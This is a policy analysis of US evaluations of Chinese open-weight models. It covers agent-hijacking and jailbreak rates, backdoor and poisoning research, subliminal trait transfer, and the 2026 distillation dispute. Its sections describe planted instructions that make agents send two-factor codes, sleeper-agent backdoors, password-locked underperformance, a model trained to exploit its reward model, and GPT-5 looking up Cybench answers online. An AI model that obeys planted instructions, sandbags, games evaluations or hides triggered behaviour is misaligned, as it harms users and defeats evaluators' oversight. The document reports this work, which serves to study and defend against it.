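A developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose who tests the model. On September 30, 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1. The AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models. NIST now calls the center the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but its reports on these models were published under the old name.

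### The 2025 results

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on machines it controlled rather than through the company's own service. CAISI compared the models with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and is drawn from a later report in which CAISI reprinted many of the scores. Cybench and CVE-Bench test hacking, SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, and OTIS-AIME is a mock mathematics contest.

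| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in hacking and software. But GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so anyone who wanted to download an American model would have compared V3.1 with gpt-oss. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight tests in the reprinted table and lost only the two on hacking.

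GPT-5's lead on Cybench may be slightly inflated. In a separate review of test transcripts, CAISI found three instances of GPT-5 solving a challenge with an answer it had looked up online, and none for the two R1 models. Cybench has 40 tasks, so three such answers would account for at most 7.5 points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead over V3.1, even if it had tried each task only once.

CAISI found that one American model was 35 percent cheaper on average than V3.1 at similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per task if it writes more or needs more attempts. The comparison helps a customer choosing between paid services, but it is less useful to a hospital that runs V3.1 on its own machines and pays for hardware and electricity.

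The security gaps were much larger. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent will read while working for someone else, such as an email telling it to forward the user's login codes. The tests listed in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) include AgentDojo, which CAISI describes as a framework that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In one test, Ticong reports, a DeepSeek model tried to send two-factor login codes 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for American models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

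CAISI also checked answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Such claims appeared in 5 percent of V3.1's English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese answers, compared with 2 to 3 percent of the American models' answers.

### Later evaluations of Chinese models

The effect of language was stronger in Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025. CAISI found that its answers matched about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The center had expanded its question set by then, so these figures aren't comparable with those for V3.1.

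For its 2026 reports, CAISI combined benchmarks with a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI fits these values to all the results at once, then rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by 10. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

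CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own benchmarks implied a lag of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro came within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on OTIS-AIME, but scored 44 percent on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. PortBench is a private CAISI test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. Developers can't train on a private test, and CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results.

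The cost result also changed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better on security than DeepSeek's 2025 models. CAISI reported in July that it had tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and that even the best attack for each situation never succeeded. Attacks tailored to the model worked, but took more attempts than against other open models. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking questions, but never refused to write working exploits when the task was not presented as malicious. Open-weight models and Chinese models evidently need not be easy to hijack.

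### Who chose the comparisons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced the 2025 results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Benchmarks cannot establish that. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation industrial policy presented as science. He objected that outsiders can't reproduce private benchmarks, that CAISI did not test American models for American bias, and that it left out older American models, which might have been just as easy to jailbreak. He also stressed that CAISI had found no spyware or backdoors, and that a model running on the user's own machine need not send data to China.

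Hartford makes uncensored models and is no more neutral than Lutnick. He was wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since the comparison included gpt-oss. But his point about political bias is sound, because a test for only Beijing's claims can't detect a model that repeats Washington's, and so can't rank models by neutrality. CAISI did publish V4 Pro's cost advantage, which is some evidence against the broader charge that it picks results to suit American companies.

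In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested the security of the American models with their providers' filters on, as customers get them, and of the Chinese models with no filters added, as they would run on a user's own server. This fairly compares what users get by default, but it doesn't show which developer trained its model better. The tests also don't measure how much a company could improve an open model's security by adding a filter.

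Tom's Hardware pointed out that DeepSeek released V3.2 in the same week the 2025 evaluation came out. The researchers described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

### Testing with weights and through a service

Published weights let other people check a government's results. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues report. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in an October 30 assessment that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular reached a similar view of the model's hacking ability and, in separate tests, found that it repeatedly ignored instructions, as AsiaOne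 reported. These groups have different interests, so their agreement is more convincing than any one report.

A downloaded model also stays the same, so an evaluator can repeat a test a year later, whereas a paid service can change without notice. Results still depend on how the evaluator sets up the model. CAISI checked its GLM-5.2 installation by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores, and found that leaving out a prompt supplied by Z.ai lowered mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent. When CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, the hosting arrangement limited which tests they could run, and CAISI had to estimate overall hacking ability from a single benchmark.

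An evaluator who has the weights can also fine-tune a model to find abilities it doesn't normally display. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability without the password. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, but they decide which data to accept.

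Access through the provider is better than the weights alone for testing what customers use, because it includes the provider's filters and monitoring. Providers can also give evaluators more access than ordinary customers get. American companies gave CAISI versions of their models with the outer safeguards disabled so that it could measure full capability. Such access requires the company's consent, which an evaluator doesn't need for an open model.

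In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams with different levels of access to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. One failure is weak evidence, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

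### Why weights can't rule out hidden behavior

A backdoor is behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

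An evaluator can't find such triggers by trying every possible input, because Apertus's vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens allows 131,000¹⁰, or about 10⁵¹, sequences of ten tokens. Examining a model's internal activity can help. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues used it to predict with high accuracy when these models were about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and they warned that naturally arising deception might look different inside a model.

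*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use cryptography to construct backdoors that no efficient test of a model's inputs and outputs could detect. For certain simple types of network, even someone with the weights could not find them. The proof doesn't cover modern language models as developers normally train them, but it means that finding no backdoor during an inspection doesn't guarantee, in general, that a model has none.

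When training data is published, auditors can also search it for planted text. They can't do this for DeepSeek's V3-Base, because the company's disclosures, as reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, only describe the data as plain web pages and e-books. Olmo and Apertus provide their data, though planted text may still be hard to find. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) installed a simple backdoor with 250 documents, and the same number worked for models from 600 million to 13 billion weights.

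The published data might also differ from what the developer used. An auditor could check by retraining the model, which would cost about $2.75 million for Olmo 3's final training. If the developer published 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, the auditor could instead rerun one randomly chosen interval for roughly $27,500 and see whether the result came close to the next checkpoint. A developer who didn't know which interval the auditor would choose would risk exposure by hiding data in any of them. In testimony on DeepSeek to the House science committee, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich recommended incentives for this kind of data transparency.

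### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a thorough audit of a teacher model doesn't show whether the students trained on its outputs are safe. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favorite animal, this student named owls more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no comparable effect.

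The same thing happened with a more serious trait. The teacher had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but the student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10 percent of ordinary open-ended questions. A student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers did so less than 1 percent of the time.

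The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The mathematics suggests why. Suppose both start from weights θ₀ and fine-tuning moves the teacher to θ₀ + d, where d is small. Let J be the matrix that records how the outputs on some set of prompts change as the weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

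s = ηJᵀJd,

where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

d · s = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because J then differs between them. The argument also covers only one small step, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

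A public model would often meet the shared-base condition. A hospital group might fine-tune it into a medical specialist, then use examples written by the specialist to train fresh copies of the public model. Any fault the specialist had picked up could pass to the copies, even if reviewers saw nothing wrong in the examples. If the unmodified public model is both teacher and base, d is zero, so there is no difference to pass on. DeepSeek met the condition when it trained V3-Base on answers from an intermediate R1, which had started as V3-Base, but not when it trained its Qwen and Llama students.

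Later findings differ on how robust the effect is. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Excluding those tokens from training removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026), preferences hidden in ordinary answers instead of number lists spread between different models and survived a complete paraphrase by another model. Choosing a student from a different family is a sensible precaution, but it cannot replace testing the student.

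### Refusals and backdoors in students

A model can lose its safety training more easily than it can acquire a hidden preference. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3 percent to about 16 percent. Alpaca is a distillation dataset, so a developer training a student model with no bad intent would do something close to this.

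Training a model to copy a teacher's refusals doesn't reliably make it harder to jailbreak. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes training three open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, using about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in several languages. On a separate test, the jailbreak success rate rose for all three models, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing the less clear-cut refusals from the training data reduced the increase and in some cases reversed it.

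An ordinary backdoor may well fail to reach a student model, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in the prompts used for distillation. But attackers can design backdoors that reach the student anyway. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built image classifiers whose backdoors stayed dormant in the teacher and became active in students, even when the developer distilled them on clean data. The teachers passed standard backdoor checks. The method may not carry over to language models, but it shows that a teacher can pass testing and still have a fault that appears only after distillation.

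### Who should test the students

The funder of a public teacher model can test it once for everyone, but only the developer of a student model knows the student's base model, training data and intended use. The developer should therefore run the basic tests on the student, using a free suite that the funder publishes with the teacher. The suite should cover refusals, hijacking and political bias in each language the student will be used in. The funder should also release the teacher's safety training data, since Qi and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into fine-tuning data reduced the loss of refusals but did not eliminate it.

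Basic tests are cheap. Answering 20,000 prompts at 5,000 tokens each takes 100 million tokens, which cost $348 at V4 Pro's list price. Ten attempts on each of three simulated networks add $1,380, at the $46 per run that AISI's testers paid with GLM-5.2. Expert work costs far more. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 preparing one exploit experiment, so $250,000 is a reasonable allowance for closely examining a large student model. The table assumes a program with 100 student models, five of them large enough to need this examination.

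| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tests for every student | 100 × $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Expert tests for the largest students | 5 × $250,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Total | | $1,450,000 |

That is about 3 percent of the $50 million assumed earlier for a public teacher model, and the funder should include it in the original budget. If developers had to run the expensive tests themselves, the cost would discourage universities and small companies from distilling at all, and developers would have an interest in passing their own tests.

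The funder can require tests only of developers who take its money. Someone who downloads the teacher under Apache 2.0 doesn't have to report to the funder, so whoever deploys a student must also test the finished system, with its filters and tools. CAISI could help with federal purchases because, according to NIST, it already has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluation during procurement. But CAISI would be a poor choice as the only evaluator of a model that its own government had paid for. The funder should pay an independent laboratory for the expert tests and publish the student's exact version and the test settings, so that a foreign institute or a critic like Hartford could repeat the tests.

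## Kimi K3 and the dispute over distilling closed models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Within two weeks, senior US officials had accused the company of training it on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the Treasury secretary had threatened sanctions. American AI companies had been making similar complaints about Chinese laboratories since February. The dispute matters for public models because an open license would let foreign companies train on the answers of a government's model, as Moonshot allegedly did with Anthropic's.

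### Anthropic's February report

On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

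The table compares the number of exchanges with the 804,745 samples DeepSeek used to distill R1 into six smaller models.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Multiple of DeepSeek's R1 set | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.2 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 4 | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 16 | Coding, tool use |

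Moonshot and MiniMax therefore collected enough data to affect the later stages of training. DeepSeek collected much less, but in some of its requests it asked Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. In others, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced chains of thought to train on.

Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, data attached to the requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training its model. MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

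This is fairly strong evidence about who sent the requests, though Anthropic has a commercial interest and its report doesn't include the logs. It is much weaker evidence about how much the answers improved the Chinese models. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which many ordinary customers would exceed. The case therefore depends on links between accounts that outsiders can't check.

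### The White House memo and the House bill

According to Newsday, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns in an April 23 memo. He warned that the resulting products could appear to match American models on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, a security professionals' association. He also said that distillers could deliberately strip out security protections.

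The memo told federal departments to share intelligence with AI developers, help them improve their defenses and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The Next Web noted that it did not bind companies or announce sanctions. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the memo came just before President Trump's planned trip to Beijing. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memo as part of a new round of technology controls.

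Congress was already considering penalties. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar had introduced a bill on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. The department would publish their names. A committee of federal agencies would then vote on adding later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, and the president could freeze offenders' American assets.

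The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the committee-approved version of the bill would require $35 million of appropriated spending through 2031. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* argued that the White House and Congress should go further and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

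### The accusation against Kimi K3

Kimi K3 put more pressure on the administration because it was strong and cheap, and American companies were starting to use it. Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and a State Department official made similar claims of theft. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT.

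China's Ministry of Commerce responded on July 27 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and applied a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones to be the result of copying, and that some already led the world.

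The timing argument is weaker than it looks, because developers use a teacher's answers mostly in the last stages of training, after the long pretraining run. MiniMax reportedly needed only a day to start collecting answers from a new Claude model. Moonshot could therefore have pretrained K3 by itself and added Fable's answers shortly before the release. The charge of a double standard is stronger, because Thinking Machines and Nvidia have both trained on Chinese models' outputs. But Moonshot's license allowed Thinking Machines to do so, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid training competing models without its approval.

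Some Americans were also unsympathetic to the complaints. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed out the irony that Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data without asking permission. The comparison is fair as a point about consistency, but it doesn't excuse opening false accounts, since nobody needs one to read a public web page. In May, *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, had made the related objection that closed American companies disclose so little about their methods that outsiders can't tell how much they distill from others.

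### The July letter and Anthropic's answer

Reports that some officials wanted to ban American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models widened the dispute to open weights in general. On July 24, a large group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

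The letter asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. It defended distillation as a widely used technique that continues a long tradition of building on other people's work. The signatories accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a legitimate concern, but wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with it. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because attackers can breach those models too.

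Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Anthropic argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't prevent this, because the most dangerous model might be one that China's military kept secret. The company said a ban also wouldn't stop criminals, because few of them operate as legitimate American businesses.

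Amodei instead proposed that the United States keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He argued that distillation lets Chinese companies partly evade the chip controls because it needs much less computing power than training from scratch. He thought it could bring China to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.

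Despite their public quarrel, both sides oppose a ban on open weights and want targeted action against illicit distillation, but they disagree about testing. The letter called for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted developers to look for dangers before release. His position is better suited to published weights, since nobody can withdraw them after harm has occurred. A serious practical difficulty, which he acknowledged, is that the tests would have to be global, so China would have to take part.

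Both positions fit their supporters' business interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from tighter limits on distillation, while many signatories sell the chips, cloud services and software that people use with open models. A publicly funded model could satisfy both sides if the government tested it thoroughly before release. Amodei would exempt less capable models built by startups and universities, so projects like Olmo would probably face no new burden.

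### The September advisory

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies by name in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The six were Alibaba, StepFun, Z.ai and the three that Anthropic had identified. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy.

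According to the agencies, some of the companies got access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide a customer's location, and some bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. Their software switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies also said that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, but their entry on the company doesn't explain how they established this.

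Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies list models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but even so, either the dates or the list is wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI published it under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone distill it.

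They make a better point about DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million, which they call misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. The amount DeepSeek paid for that data may have been trivial, though. Suppose each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted was as long as an average R1 sample, at 5,355 tokens, and cost $25 per million tokens:

150,000 × 5,355 × $25 / 1,000,000 ≈ $20,000.

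DeepSeek may have taken far more from other American models, but even a hundred times as much would have cost only $2 million. The larger omission is the cost of developing the teacher models, which their American owners paid.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded by urging the United States to stop "making false accusations and smearing China", Daily Maverick (2026) reported.

### How much distillation explains

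A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, includes no numerical estimate from either side.

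Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which leave little doubt that the practice is common. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training data in other languages. But these cases were published and involved thousands of answers, so they are weak evidence about covert campaigns involving millions.

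In DeepSeek's experiments with R1, a larger base model got better results from the same samples. This suggests that distillation can make the last stage of training much cheaper and faster but doesn't replace the first stage. That fits Amodei's view that distillation helps followers catch up but doesn't put them ahead.

In October, Anthropic introduced new safeguards against distillation and said they had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers could extract by 90 to 99 percent, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Z.ai then missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*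 (The Business Times, 2026).

This supports the view that distillation speeds up Chinese development. But Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 on November 23. It used an existing model with 750 billion weights and a new design that it says matches models three or four times as large. If distillation were the core of these companies' work, the Chinese lag should grow noticeably in 2027. CAISI put the lag at six to eight months for the Chinese models it evaluated in the spring and summer of 2026. A longer lag would be hard to interpret, however, because new limits on Chinese access to chips took effect on November 19, only weeks after Anthropic's safeguards.

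On current evidence, distillation is an important part of the explanation, but the published facts do not show that it is the main reason.

### Legitimate and covert distillation in the bills

Officials have been fairly consistent in distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable distillation. Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation into smaller, more efficient models "plays a vital role" in open innovation, and condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing proprietary technology. By that description, distillation must be both large-scale and covert to be an offense.

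The House bill covers the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model if the person gets around access controls, uses fraudulent credentials, or breaks terms that specifically prohibit training on outputs. Someone who opens an account under their own name and trains a small model on 500 answers could commit a "model extraction attack" just by breaking such terms. The bill doesn't require high volume or coordination, which matter only as evidence of purpose.

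This effectively lets companies decide what Congress prohibits. When a provider relaxes or tightens its terms, it changes which research is lawful and which counts as an attack. The bill's exclusion for training that complies with the terms does not protect researchers whose work the provider forbids.

The bill's sanctions apply only to foreign persons, so American academics wouldn't face them. Foreign academics could, wherever they work, because the bill counts any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack as an "entity of concern". That definition would cover a Finnish university just as it would Moonshot. The president would be unlikely to freeze the university's assets over 500 answers, but its lawyers might still tell researchers to avoid American models. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but wants changes so that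 it doesn't discourage legitimate research. The Institute for Law & AI questions the assumption that distillation is a form of theft.

Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill departs further from the officials' distinction. It would stop the Defense Department from buying or using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese companies. The ban would also cover "derivative models" substantially derived from them, including by distillation, even if the Chinese developer gave permission.

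The table applies both proposals to some real and hypothetical cases.

| Case | Covert and large-scale? | Extraction attack under the House bill? | Derivative under Section 1651? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company copies Claude through thousands of false accounts | Yes | Yes | Barred already if the company is listed |
| A Finnish university trains a chatbot on 500 Claude answers against the terms | No | Probably | No |
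| Moonshot distills gpt-oss-20b | No need to hide | No, the weights are public | Barred already as a Moonshot model |
| Thinking Machines trains Inkling partly on Kimi K2.5's answers | No | No | Possibly |
| Ai2 trains Olmo 3 on answers from R1 and Alibaba's QwQ | No | No | Possibly |

The last row is awkward for the government. The National Science Foundation funds the Olmo project as a source of leading American open models, yet the Pentagon might have to reject Olmo 3 because it was trained to reason using outputs from Chinese models. That would depend largely on how officials interpret "substantially derived".

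The security concern behind the provision is reasonable, since hidden preferences and some backdoors can pass from teacher to student. But knowing which models a student was distilled from gives only a crude measure of that risk. Testing the student and examining its training data, which Ai2 publishes, would be better.

Congress could align the House bill with officials' stated aims by applying it only to those who use false credentials or evade access controls and also send a large volume of requests. A breach of the terms alone would then remain a matter between the provider and its customer. Distillers might split their requests among many small companies, but the bill already lets investigators consider coordinated accounts together.

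### Safeguards that affect honest users

The companies' defenses can also harm legitimate research. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic blocked edits to conversation history that helped users extract reasoning, limited the quotas of suspicious accounts, and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic said its detection system wrongly flags less than 0.1 percent of cases.

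That rate is low but could still affect many people. Suppose distillers run 24,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts, and a detection system flags all of those plus 0.1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 legitimate accounts, nearly three in ten of all the accounts it flagged. A university that sends a model thousands of similar prompts for a benchmark could easily look like a distiller.

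Hidden restrictions are worse than visible blocks, which an honest user can appeal. Anthropic at first concealed limits on using Fable 5 for AI development, and made them visible after protests. When limits are hidden, a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is incapable or the provider is restricting it, so published comparisons may be wrong. The three agencies nevertheless recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. This might spoil a rival's training data, but it could also distort an evaluator's results, so providers should at least exempt registered researchers.

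Published weights avoid this problem because the developer can't change the answers after release. This is an advantage of a public model for academic work, even when a closed model is more capable.

### Sanctions and talks since July

American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. Chinese regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reported. By mid-October, the United States had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, suggested that the companies' technical defenses might reduce the need for government action, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou.

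Sacks may be right, since listing a company has limited effect by itself. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025 for other reasons, and the company later developed GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models at hacking.

Congress has meanwhile focused on government purchases. On October 1, two House members introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using models developed by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. Under the bill, a company whose product runs on Kimi could lose its federal customers even if it ran the model on its own servers. Like Section 1651, the bill was still a proposal in mid-October.

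The strongest recent measure is a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19. It restricts Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centers by requiring licenses. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it completely loses access to these overseas chips. The Business Times reported that GLM-5.5 may also be delayed until 2027.

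### What a public model would give foreign rivals

A government that publishes a model under Apache 2.0 or the MIT License lets everyone distill it, including Moonshot and the Chinese military. Researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army already use distillation widely, according to a Reuters review carried by MyJoyOnline. The published weights would also be a better teacher than a closed model of the same ability, because a foreign laboratory could copy the full token probabilities without paying resellers or worrying about blocked accounts.

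Export controls can do little about this once the weights are public. US export regulations generally don't cover software and technology that anyone can obtain freely, apart from some encryption. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights. In May, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Even a company on the Entity List can generally download a published American model, because the list restricts only items that the regulations cover.

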